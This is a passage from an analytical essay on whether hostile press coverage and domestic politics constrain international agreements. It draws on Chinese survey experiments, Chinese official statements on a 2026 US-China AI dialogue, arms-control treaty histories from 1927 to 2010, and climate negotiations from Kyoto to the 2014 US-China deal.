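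These experiments measure how people react within a few minutes to a government's words and deeds. None isolates the effect of growing up with nationalist coverage, which the second account depends on. Yue comes closest, by comparing surveys from before and after two real conflicts, the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands and the trade war. Hostility to foreigners rose moderately, but general support for the government did not change.

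It is also unclear how much disapproval matters to leaders who face no voters, since on Goldfien's theory they need little credibility with the public. Li and Chen found that a sizable share of respondents would complain on social media, to government agencies or to the National People's Congress. They suspect that leaders take notice because online anger could turn into protest. But a survey can't show that a leader ever dropped a concession for that reason.

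### What people will tell a pollster

Chinese respondents may also hide what they think. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* compares direct questions about the Communist Party with a "list experiment", in which people report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose one group sees three harmless statements and agrees with 1.8 on average, while a second group sees the same three plus a statement of support for the party and agrees with 2.4. The difference of 0.6 implies that 60 percent support the party, without any individual revealing an opinion.

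More than 90 percent of respondents supported the party when asked directly. Support was between 50 and 70 percent under the list method, and even that may be too high because some people distrust any survey. According to USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, direct surveys exaggerate support by up to 28.5 percentage points. The researchers also estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40 percent of citizens from joining protests against the regime, which makes online anger less likely to lead to street protests.

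Some are less pessimistic about Chinese surveys. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* describes work by Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu of Stanford, who found that people held diverse views and were willing to share them despite the risks. Li and Chen's respondents were willing to criticize foreign policy, since 41 percent disapproved of the government's conduct in the scenarios and 33 percent approved.

Concealment also distorts randomised experiments less than it does ordinary polls. If fear inflates approval equally in every group, the differences between groups are unaffected. If it mostly silences people who are angry about a retreat, the experiments understate the audience cost. Li and Chen's respondents were online volunteers who were younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole.

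None of these experiments asked about AI. The Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey preferred national rules to international ones, but that could reflect nationalism, confidence in their own regulators, or a belief that this was the safe answer to give.

### Chinese official statements on AI in 2026

If the party uses its press to signal, the tone of AI coverage should change with its diplomacy, and the first shift in 2026 fits that pattern. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that when a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry on 7 May about a possible AI dialogue with Washington, the ministry said there was "no information available at this time". Trump and Xi then agreed in Beijing to start one, and the tone warmed after their decision. By 19 May a ministry spokesman was saying that the two countries needed to work together,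 and on 1 June the state-run China Daily published Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026).

On 25 June, People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* (2026) endorsed the planned dialogue but still accused American companies and politicians of smearing Chinese AI. An expert quoted in the article said that some Americans were overstretching the concept of national security to stir up hostility to China.

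Xi used almost the same phrase three weeks later, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", the German broadcaster DW reported. In the same speech he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes that line in its collection of favourable statements, compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of catastrophe from AI. Officials and editors could cite either statement without departing from the official line.

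The harshest criticism came just before the talks, on 30 August, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as a frequent outlet for official policy thinking. The post demanded proof, before any "substantive" talks, that American AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also accused Washington of trying to turn its own safety boundaries into global rules as part of a wider effort to contain China's technology.

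Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks China's fear of containment is sincere. Washington has cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and Chinese officials could reasonably expect it to use AI safety in the same way.

Three weeks after the post, the talks went ahead. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had agreed to continue them. Either the condition was less strict than it sounded, it was met in private, or officials could waive it. The state-run China Daily published *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) on 24 September and *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) on 9 October, both with a cooperative theme.

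The tone hardened before the meeting and softened afterward, which looks like a government making demands and then compromising. But the August post may have been a reply to Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies over the summer, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a model close to the American frontier. Some of the apparent softening may also reflect a difference in audience, since People's Daily Online and China Daily published their articles in English for foreigners, while Yuyuan Tantian writes for people in China. Only a count of Chinese-language coverage over the whole year could show whether the tone really softened.

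Countries that don't direct their press can also have a gap between their public words and their diplomacy. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) described one in Washington in the week of the UN speech.

The Chinese statements contain little that would be hard to retract. Opposing the overstretching of national security doesn't rule out any particular agreement. Xiao observes that Beijing has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, and regards this as a weakness because it lets the United States shape the talks. Weiss and Dafoe's evidence suggests it is also an advantage, since the public can't punish officials for abandoning a position they never stated.

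Quek and Johnston's results suggest that Beijing could present limits on AI at home as a UN initiative, for instance, or as protection for China's development. They also suggest that a limit accepted under American threats would be harder to justify to the public. Xiao's advice to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue is consistent with this. But Quek and Johnston's experiment concerned military threats, and Yue's respondents became more willing to compromise as economic pressure grew.

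Xi made safety one of the four pillars of his July speech, as Xiao notes. He urged countries to set up laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and to keep AI "always under human control".

Xi spoke two months after agreeing to the dialogue and two months before it took place, so he may have been preparing party officials for a deal. He may also have been responding to growing concern among Chinese researchers, who published roughly 60 percent more papers per month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to figures Thorbecke cites. Neither explanation shows what Xi or his advisers privately believe about the danger. Still, a Chinese official who wants limits on AI can now quote Xi to colleagues, which should be some help to people like the safety advocates whose difficulties Samm Sacks heard about in Shanghai in 2025.

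## What arms control shows

The AI dialogue between the United States and China is too new for anyone to know whether hostile coverage has changed it, but arms control offers completed negotiations to study. For about a century the US has negotiated limits on ships and missiles with rivals that its newspapers distrusted, and archives and memoirs now reveal much of what the negotiators were thinking. This record is a better guide to the US government than to China's, because the outcome of most of the best-known disputes depended on a vote in the US Senate.

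### Geneva, 1927

In 1922 the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The first three met in Geneva in June 1927 to extend the limits to smaller warships, and soon got stuck on cruisers, the fast ships that navies used to protect or raid merchant shipping. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, most of them small ones with six-inch guns, to guard its empire's trade routes. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994) puts the British demand at about 608,000 tons. The Americans wanted a ceiling of 400,000 tons and the freedom to build large cruisers with eight-inch guns.

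American shipbuilders calculated that limits on cruisers might cost them as much as $54 million. In March 1927 they hired William Shearer, a naval publicist, who went to the Geneva naval conference with press credentials from the New York Daily News and gave reporters a daily anti-British bulletin. In Time's *Army & Navy* (1929), Wythe Williams of The New York Times recalled that hardly any correspondents felt they could ignore these bulletins. Even British reporters consulted Shearer's tables of ships and guns, which drew on a booklet by the US Navy's General Board, and admitted that the figures were correct. Newspapers in the British Empire could be hostile too. The Auckland Star (1927) in New Zealand blamed the Americans for the conference's failure.

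None of this seems to have caused the deadlock. The American delegates learned the British cruiser figure in June, and the British delegation didn't ask London for information about Shearer until 2 July. Three days later an American admiral announced that his government would not consider more than 400,000 tons. In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise that would have allowed Britain and the US 500,000 tons each of cruisers and other small surface warships. American naval advisers opposed it. The British cabinet was no keener and called its delegates home for consultation. Frank Schofield, an American admiral, had already told a colleague that "we could quite well afford to break up the conference". The conference ended without a treaty on 4 August.

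Fanning concludes that Shearer "made little real difference". French journalists, rather than Shearer, were the first to reveal the British cruiser figure, which was the biggest leak. Shearer's own statements are unreliable because they changed with his interests. When he sued the shipbuilders for $257,655 in back pay in 1929, he said he had spent large sums to "break up" the conference, according to Time's *National Affairs*. When senators questioned him, he said he did not claim to have broken it up, according to *Naval Propagandist*, a newspaper report of the hearing.

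Press coverage affected how the delegates behaved. The British insisted on a public session because they thought reporters had misrepresented them, while the American and Japanese chief delegates feared that positions would harden once stated in public. The publicity from the session on 14 July did not end the bargaining, since Britain and Japan reached their compromise within three days.

Fanning's main explanation is that neither President Calvin Coolidge nor Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin wanted a deal enough to overrule his admirals, as President Warren Harding had done in 1922. Later events support this. By 1930 Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, who both wanted limits, had taken office. Britain had cut its demand from 70 cruisers to 50, the Americans accepted 18 heavy cruisers instead of the 21 their navy wanted, and the three powers signed a treaty in London.

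Hoover helped move press opinion the same way by encouraging the Senate to investigate Shearer, whose case he thought might make a "useful public example". Fanning says the scandal did much to turn editorial writers and members of Congress against the arms builders.

### SALT II, 1979

Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, in June 1979. Carter needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and opponents were already campaigning against it. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* describes a 62-page report in which retired military officers called the treaty an "act of phased surrender". Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

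The most damaging story was about Cuba. *The Stupidity of "Intelligence"* recounts that on 18 July the Washington Star reported Senator Richard Stone's suspicion that Soviet combat troops were on the island, in breach of the settlement of the 1962 missile crisis. Stone was a Florida Democrat facing re-election, with many Cuban exiles among his voters. An aide to Jesse Helms, a Republican senator who opposed the treaty, passed a similar tip to ABC Television, according to *Cuban Crisis Mishandled, Insiders and Outsiders Agree*, a press report from that autumn.

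US intelligence agencies looked harder, and on 17 August a satellite photographed a Soviet unit on manoeuvres. On 30 August Frank Church, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the treaty's formal sponsor, announced the discovery of a Soviet brigade. He was in his home state of Idaho, where he faced a strong conservative challenge. Time's *The Storm over Cuba* reported that officials had briefed him by telephone, and that Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, did not discourage him from going public. The Los Angeles Times' *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*, an opinion piece from 1987, gives a different account, in which someone leaked the intelligence to the press and journalists then rang Church at home.

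Senator Church said there was no likelihood that the Senate would ratify SALT II while the Soviet troops remained in Cuba. His committee interrupted its hearings on the treaty for a month to investigate the brigade. Carter and Vance declared the status quo unacceptable, which was a mistake, because Moscow refused to move the troops and had broken no agreement by keeping them there. A review then concluded that the unit had been in Cuba for 17 years, and Carter had to explain on television why he would accept its presence after calling it unacceptable. *Carter's Speech May Have Cost SALT Some Ground in the Senate* (Kaiser, 1979), in the Washington Post, reported that he seemed to have lost ground among swing senators, one of whom called him "a gullible pacifist". In late December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to halt the debate on the treaty.

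The timetable is the best evidence that the story mattered. Time reported that opinion in the Senate had been moving towards the treaty before the August recess. The committee was due to finish by mid-October and the full Senate to debate for about a month, so a vote would have come in mid-November, about six weeks before the invasion. According to the National Interest, approval was quite possible without the row over the brigade. Kreps and colleagues cite the historian Dan Caldwell, who judged that the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in the second half of August, but the Senate could not have voted then because Congress was in recess.

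There is also good evidence that the brigade story was not fatal to the treaty. The committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November. Senator Sam Nunn, whose lead other senators were expected to follow, was bargaining for defence spending to rise by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, and Carter announced about 4 percent on 12 December. Nunn still wasn't satisfied, and five days later he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about America's military decline. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate and another possible ally, had come out against the treaty on 27 June, three weeks before the Star's report.

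The story made an important error by suggesting that the troops were new. Officials corrected this within weeks, but the correction hurt Carter more than it helped him because it showed that he had made demands over nothing. Senators also asked, reasonably, how the government could monitor Soviet missiles if it had taken years to identify a brigade 90 miles from Florida. Intelligence analysts replied that missile tests are much easier to detect than a small unit using the same equipment as the Cuban army.

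Reporters got the story of the brigade from politicians and intelligence agencies, as the view that the press follows officials would predict. Church's behaviour fits the other view better. He favoured the treaty, but he appears to have put it at risk because he was afraid of looking soft to voters in Idaho. He and Stone both took a tough line, and both still lost their seats in 1980.

The voters who worried senators were not typical. Harris polls in 1977, 1978 and 1979 found that between 67 and 80 percent of Americans favoured a SALT agreement in principle, although a January 1979 poll found that most people did not know which countries were negotiating. Letters to senators could suggest much more opposition. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, supported the treaty, but many letters and petitions against it came from West Virginia, the state he represented, according to the Byrd Center's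 *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*.

### The test ban, 1963

The first major nuclear treaty also drew hostile letters. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests. But an underground test can look like an earthquake, and they could not agree on how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate each year. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections and the Soviets were offering three. In July they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

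Domestic opposition was one reason for the gap. President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept much less than seven inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained that he had struggled to persuade his ministers to accept three. In May, 34 senators sponsored a resolution in favour of the narrower ban, which needed no inspectors. Negotiators therefore had a fair idea of what the Senate would approve and signed something very close to it.

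Early letters to Congress ran heavily against the 1963 test ban treaty, by some accounts fifteen to one. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, told senators that it would endanger American security. In early August Kennedy met supporters of the treaty to plan a response. They included Norman Cousins, the editor of Saturday Review, who had carried private messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Their Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban bought advertisements, recruited business leaders, clergy, scientists and trade unionists as spokesmen, and concentrated on the states of undecided senators.

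The share of Americans who approved of the treaty without reservation rose from 52 percent in July to 81 percent in September, according to Harris polls. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, with 76 percent of voting Republicans and 83 percent of voting Democrats in favor.

Other factors besides the campaign also helped. The Cuban missile crisis was less than a year old, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, Kennedy promised to continue underground testing, maintain the weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve detection. Kreps and colleagues describe Henry Jackson, who later opposed SALT II, as a crucial endorser.

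The July poll also suggests that the hostile letters were a poor measure of public opinion. About half the country supported the treaty outright while the mail ran strongly against it. Letters come from people who care enough to write, and opponents had organised sooner. It is encouraging for supporters of an AI agreement that a minority's head start can be overcome, but Kennedy and Cousins had to start their campaign within days of the signing.

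### The INF treaty, 1987

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

The fiercest attacks came from Reagan's own side. National Review, a conservative magazine he had long admired, called the agreement a suicide pact, and conservative activists ran newspaper advertisements comparing him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement. There were also damaging leaks. The Los Angeles Times listed one in September about Soviet test missiles that had flown over Hawaii, and one in October, when Helms released intelligence reports on two Soviet installations. Helms contended that these broke an earlier treaty, but they were 15 years old. The newspaper's writer saw the leaks as an attempt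 to repeat 1979.

Opponents failed to block the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In May 1988 the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, with 91 percent of Republicans in favour. Goldfien considers Reagan's reputation as a hawk crucial to this support.

Richard Nixon had handled critics in a similar position in 1972, when he signed SALT I, the first agreement limiting long-range missiles. Kreps and colleagues quote his instruction to his aide Alexander Haig to approach senators and "very important opinion makers who are on the right" and try to mute their criticism. Haig said the right wing of the Republican Party had "nowhere else to go". Conservative voters who disliked Nixon's or Reagan's treaty were unlikely to prefer a Democrat.

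Reagan also had a treaty that was easy to defend. The Soviet Union had to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and Moscow accepted inspectors on its soil. The Democrats controlled the Senate, and most of them had wanted arms control for years. Relations were improving too. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan on 15 May 1988, 12 days before the vote. In 1979, they had invaded while SALT II was waiting for a Senate vote. A dovish president might have won the vote with the same terms and the same news from Afghanistan, so the case doesn't prove that Reagan's reputation was necessary.

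Some senators did have doubts about the terms, and in May they held up the debate until American and Soviet officials had settled a dispute over how inspections would work. This is a small example of what Schelling described, in which resistance at home wins something from the other side. But most of these senators intended to vote yes, and they wanted something specific that Moscow could easily give.

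### New START, 2010

Barack Obama's treaty with Russia, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and replaced an inspection system that had expired in 2009. Kreps and colleagues compare it with the Moscow Treaty, which George W. Bush signed in 2002. Bush's treaty had a looser limit of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads and no inspections of its own. Senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty" as the Senate had ever considered, but the Senate approved it by 95 votes to 0.

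New START had a much worse reception. Mitt Romney, who was preparing to run for president, wrote in the Washington Post that it could be Obama's worst foreign policy mistake. Republican senators objected that it might restrict missile defence and that it ignored short-range nuclear weapons, in which Russia had a ten-to-one advantage. Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he did not know what the US would get out of it except another deal for the president to announce.

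In the Pew poll, 83 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the treaty, but a majority still supported it. Public anger therefore can't have helped the treaty's opponents much, though senators may have worried about the small number of activists who vote in party primaries.

The administration mainly negotiated with Kyl. Officials spoke or wrote to him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons and their factories when he sent the treaty to the Senate, and added $4.1 billion in November, after Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections. Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept offering the money, turned to the Republican senator Bob Corker, and recruited Republican former secretaries of state to write an article endorsing the treaty. The Senate approved it in December by 71 votes to 26, with about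 a third of Republicans in favour. If the vote had waited until January, Obama would have needed about fourteen Republican votes instead of nine.

Being seen as a dove may have lost Obama votes, but it can't explain the whole difference between 95–0 and 71–26. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, whereas they doubted that Obama had made the best deal he could. But Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, Republicans and Democrats had grown further apart, and New START's inspection rules were new and gave senators more to examine. Nor can all the modernisation money count as a concession, since Obama agreed that some modernisation was necessary.

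### The comprehensive test ban, 1999

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. It banned every nuclear explosion, including the underground tests that Kennedy had left out. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 48 votes to 51, which was 19 short of the 67 it needed. Only 7 percent of Republicans who voted supported it.

Hostile coverage seems to have had little to do with this. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) notes that the treaty had overwhelming public support. The damaging material came from specialists. Several former defence secretaries wrote to oppose the treaty, and ten days before the vote the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not reliably monitor very small Russian tests. The report was unwelcome but, as far as anyone knows, accurate.

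Helms had kept the treaty in his committee for two years while Democrats demanded a vote. Kyl and a few colleagues quietly gathered enough opponents to defeat it, and the Republican leadership then offered a vote at short notice. The Democrats accepted before counting how many senators supported the treaty. When Clinton and 62 senators asked for a delay, a small group of Republicans refused.

Bower explains that senators could ignore the polls because most voters find arms control technical, leave it to politicians and don't punish a senator for voting the wrong way. The Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, when Clinton also faced a Republican majority and the public also overwhelmingly supported the treaty. Bower argues that the fate of such treaties depends on whether the president leads a coalition for them in the Senate. For the chemical weapons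 treaty, Clinton had won the endorsement of Bob Dole, the Republican he had beaten in the 1996 election, and had agreed to a reorganisation of the State Department that Helms wanted. In 1999 he had no comparable ally and little time to find one.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Main sources of hostile material | Result | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1927 | A lobbyist working for shipbuilders | No treaty | Leaders unwilling to overrule their admirals |
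| Test ban, 1963 | Sceptical scientists, letter writers | Approved 80–19 | Fear of fallout, no need for inspectors, promises to the military |
| SALT II, 1979 | Senators and their aides, intelligence leaks | No vote | Invasion of Afghanistan, existing opposition |
| INF, 1987 | Conservative activists, a Republican senator | Approved 93–5 | Favourable terms, better relations with Moscow |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | Former officials, Republican senators | Rejected 48–51 | Doubts about verification, a weak campaign for the treaty |
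| New START, 2010 | Republican politicians | Approved 71–26 | Money for modernisation, a popular but little-known treaty |

SALT II gives the most support to the view that hostile coverage narrows what a government can do, because the treaty's own sponsor turned against it for fear of voters. The 1963 negotiations offer some support. Kennedy gave up the comprehensive ban partly because of what he expected from the Senate, and such expectations rarely leave a record. But Soviet reluctance to admit inspectors would have been a problem even with a friendly Senate. Geneva and the 1999 vote offer almost no support.

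People with a stake in the outcome supplied nearly all the hostile material, as indexing predicts. Coverage followed whichever officials and experts were willing to talk, not simply the government's position. In five of the six cases, the most effective critics were fighting their own president's policy. A president who signs an AI agreement with China should expect the worst stories to come from people inside the government who have security clearances and think the deal is a mistake.

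The cases support the idea that a dove can win approval for a treaty by offering something in return. Kennedy, Carter and Obama all made promises about defence to win over sceptics, and two of the three got their treaties. Nixon also offered a new submarine and a bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said that the administration had been "determined" to go ahead with them anyway. The cases give very little support to Schelling's idea that public hostility wins better terms abroad. Apart from the dispute over INF inspections, none includes a clear concession that a foreign government made because of American opinion.

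Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate approved all nine. Democrats signed six, and it approved four. That looks like a hawk's advantage, but if the president's party made no difference, both failures would still fall to Democrats about one time in seven:

(6 × 5) / (15 × 14) = 1/7

The treaties also waited very different lengths of time between signature and Senate vote, and a longer wait leaves more time for leaks, elections and invasions. Kennedy's test ban treaty waited seven weeks. SALT II had been waiting for six months when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the comprehensive test ban waited three years. Slower treaties can still pass, as the INF treaty did after nearly six months and New START did after more than eight. But delay would be unusually risky for an AI agreement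 because AI incidents are now frequent. Any of them could disrupt ratification, as reports of a Soviet brigade in Cuba did for SALT II.

### Why famous failures are a biased sample

People remember the Soviet brigade because SALT II failed. Of the 15 treaties, 13 won Senate approval, 12 of them with at least 80 votes. Few people could name the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which passed 98 to 0. Kennedy, Reagan and Obama won despite hostile stories, but someone who studied only Geneva and SALT II, which also faced them, might conclude that such stories defeat agreements. A fair test would include every agreement and compare its outcome with how hostile the coverage was before anyone knew the result. Nobody seems to have done this for arms control.

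The list of 15 treaties has the opposite bias because it includes only treaties that presidents signed, so it omits the 1927 conference and the comprehensive ban that Kennedy gave up. Presidents can also hold a treaty back for fear of losing. The Senate approved the 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty 98–0, but not until 1990, which makes it only a limited success. The failures overstate the power of hostile coverage and the list of signed treaties understates it, and there is no good way to calculate how far the two errors cancel out.

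The history of arms control may also lead us to underestimate industry opposition to an AI agreement. Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups get directly involved in arms control, and those that do tend to be ideological. AI companies would have far more money at stake in a cap on training than the shipbuilders had in cruisers, and they already pay for political advertising about China, so the 1927 conference is more relevant than its age suggests. Many reporters in Geneva suspected somebody was paying Shearer, but the public learned the details only two years later, because he thought the shipbuilders still owed him money.

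## What climate talks show

Unlike most arms control treaties, climate agreements have faced opposition from organised industry since governments began negotiating them. For most of that time, American opponents have also argued that emissions limits would give China an advantage. Both kinds of opposition make the climate talks a useful comparison for AI.

### Kyoto, 1997

The US Senate approved the first climate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, which set only voluntary goals. In Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate binding limits on rich countries' emissions in time for a conference in Kyoto in December 1997. They exempted developing countries, including China and India, from new commitments. American legislators objected from the start. At a House hearing in March 1995, some asked for reassurance that the US would not sign a treaty that left out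 major emitters.

On 25 July 1997 the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, named after Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), advised against signing any treaty that set new emissions limits for rich countries unless it also set limits for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but at least 62 of the 95 senators would have had to change their minds for such a treaty to win two-thirds of the Senate.

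Most of the advertising against Kyoto came after this vote. On 24 September The Christian Science Monitor's *Global Warming Confusion* reported that a group of industry associations and trade unions had just launched a $13 million campaign. Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads* preserves two of its television advertisements. In one, a man filling his car hears that a UN treaty could add 50 cents to a gallon of petrol while China, India and Mexico are exempt. In the other, a hand cuts up a map of the world until the US is nearly alone. Both end with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work", which roughly matches the Senate's first condition.

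Some hostile material appeared before the vote. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, ran an advertisement in The New York Times in June, according to Inside Climate News' *GCC's 1997 Newspaper Ad Opposing the Kyoto Protocol* (2018). On the morning of the vote, The Wall Street Journal printed two articles against the treaty, and Hagel had them copied into the official record. But by then the resolution had 65 sponsors.

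Industry probably influenced senators more through hearings and commissioned research than through newspapers. *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (Congressional Record, 1997) shows that Hagel relied on testimony from manufacturers, farmers and trade unions, and on a consultancy's forecast of slower economic growth. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) lists commissioning economic studies among the coalition's main activities. The campaign had not turned the public against the treaty by 1998, when polls found that a strong majority of Americans wanted the Senate to ratify it.

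The senators who voted for the resolution wanted different things. Byrd thought human activity was probably warming the planet and governments should act at once. He suggested that developing countries could start with modest commitments suited to their level of development, so he might have voted for a treaty with better terms. Hagel doubted the science and opposed letting countries trade emissions allowances. He also asked whether an international police force would inspect American companies and shut them down. John Kerry, then a senator from Massachusetts, voted yes but observed that some of the sponsors did not want any treaty.

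### What the delegation could still offer

When the American delegates reached Kyoto, they had nothing to offer that both the Senate and the developing countries would accept. The Senate insisted on commitments from China and India, and the Clinton administration had agreed in Berlin not to ask for them. A draft article would have let developing countries volunteer for binding limits. The conference chairman dropped it after China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia objected, but a voluntary clause would not have met the Senate's terms anyway.

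The delegates could still bargain over everything else. They won emissions trading and a five-year period for meeting targets. They had held out for an American target of returning emissions to their 1990 level, but accepted a cut of 7 percent below it after Vice President Al Gore arrived and told them to show more flexibility. Gore then said that the Clinton administration would not send the protocol to the Senate until important developing countries took part. The administration signed it in November 1998 but never submitted it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

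Putnam's theory predicts that negotiators will consider only deals they can get ratified. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party*, interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers to find out why the Kyoto Protocol was an exception. The explanation with the most support was that Clinton and Gore had already given up on the Senate and wanted to look climate-friendly. If so, the Senate's hostility made American promises more generous, because a leader who expects to lose the vote whatever the terms has no domestic reason to bargain hard. Other interviewees called this explanation cynical and pointed out that the administration spent the next three years looking for a version the Senate might accept.

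A second explanation was that foreign negotiators thought the Senate was bluffing. Byrd later said he had meant to strengthen the administration's hand, which is Schelling's tactic. One German interviewee said it was hard to know whether American hints of trouble were real "or just part of a poker game". The Europeans did make concessions, including on emissions trading. But the Senate's main complaint was about China and India, and the Europeans couldn't make concessions for them.

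German negotiators faced the opposite pressure at home. Their public expected an ambitious treaty, and one negotiator recalled that if they had brought back something far weaker, "we would have been in big trouble". Alarm about a danger can therefore narrow the range of acceptable deals as well as widen it. Voters frightened of AI might accept intrusive inspections but regard a vague declaration as worse than nothing, because it would let governments claim to have dealt with the problem.

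### Copenhagen, 2009

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what should follow the Kyoto Protocol's first emissions targets. A few weeks earlier, hackers had released hundreds of emails between climate scientists from the University of East Anglia. Sceptics said the messages undermined the case that people were changing the climate. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reported as fact that leading scientists had manipulated evidence. Inquiries found no such fraud, but only after the conference had ended.

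Mohammad Al-Sabban, Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator, used the emails to question climate science. He told BBC News (2009) that there appeared to be "no relationship whatsoever between human activities and climate change", and that he expected the affair to have a huge impact on the talks. At the opening session he said that trust in the science was "definitely shaken".

Saudi Arabia's aims seem to have stayed the same. Montana Public Radio (2009) reported that the country had disputed the science for years, then stalled and demanded $100 billion to $200 billion for lost oil revenue, and returned to disputing the science after the emails appeared. Its officials feared for their oil exports throughout. An American embassy cable from early 2010, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, also describes Saudi concern about future demand for oil. The emails gave Al-Sabban a new argument for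 his government's existing position, and there is no sign that they changed any other delegation's position. A later commentator on HuffPost called sceptical science a "non-issue" in the negotiations and could recall no government trying to raise it since.

Copenhagen failed for other reasons. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change — Made in USA?*, a study that applies Putnam's framework to two decades of climate talks, describes a dispute over the form of the treaty. The European Union and many developing countries wanted binding cuts for rich countries, as in Kyoto. President Obama wanted voluntary pledges from all countries, because he could not get binding ones through the Senate. As *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2019) recounts, he settled the outline of a deal with Brazil, South Africa, India and China in a closed meeting after midnight. Other governments refused to adopt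 it, objecting that it was unfair and probably ineffective, and that they had not helped draft it. They also remembered Kyoto, where American negotiators had shaped a treaty that the US then abandoned.

In the weeks after the 2009 Copenhagen summit, British newspapers carried claims that China had wrecked the deal. Ed Miliband, Britain's climate secretary, wrote in The Guardian that China had vetoed global targets for 2050. China did resist binding targets, but so did the US, which accounts blaming only China left out. Coverage that appeared after the conference can't have caused its failure, and it didn't stop governments from formally adopting most of the Copenhagen Accord's terms in Cancún a year later. It may even have helped afterwards, since *Getting past "You go first"*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, lists international pressure to behave responsibly among China's reasons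 for making a climate deal with the US in 2014.

### An agreement that needed no vote

Obama could not persuade the Senate, so his negotiators changed the legal form of the agreement. An American president can join some international agreements without a Senate vote. A climate deal could qualify only if its binding duties were procedural, repeated what the Senate had accepted in 1992, or matched existing American law. This ruled out new binding cuts, so the negotiators proposed "pledge and review", in which each country chooses its own target and reports on its progress.

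American officials first had to persuade China, which they did in private. John Podesta, an adviser to Obama, told the South China Morning Post (*How a deal was sealed*) that early in 2014 they found their Chinese counterparts interested but not eager. Obama wrote privately to Xi Jinping in March and raised the idea in person later that month, but Xi was noncommittal. According to The Irrawaddy, the breakthrough came in September, when a Chinese vice premier brought Obama a message from Xi that they should get it done. In November the two presidents announced in Beijing that the US would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, and that China's emissions would stop growing by about 2030.

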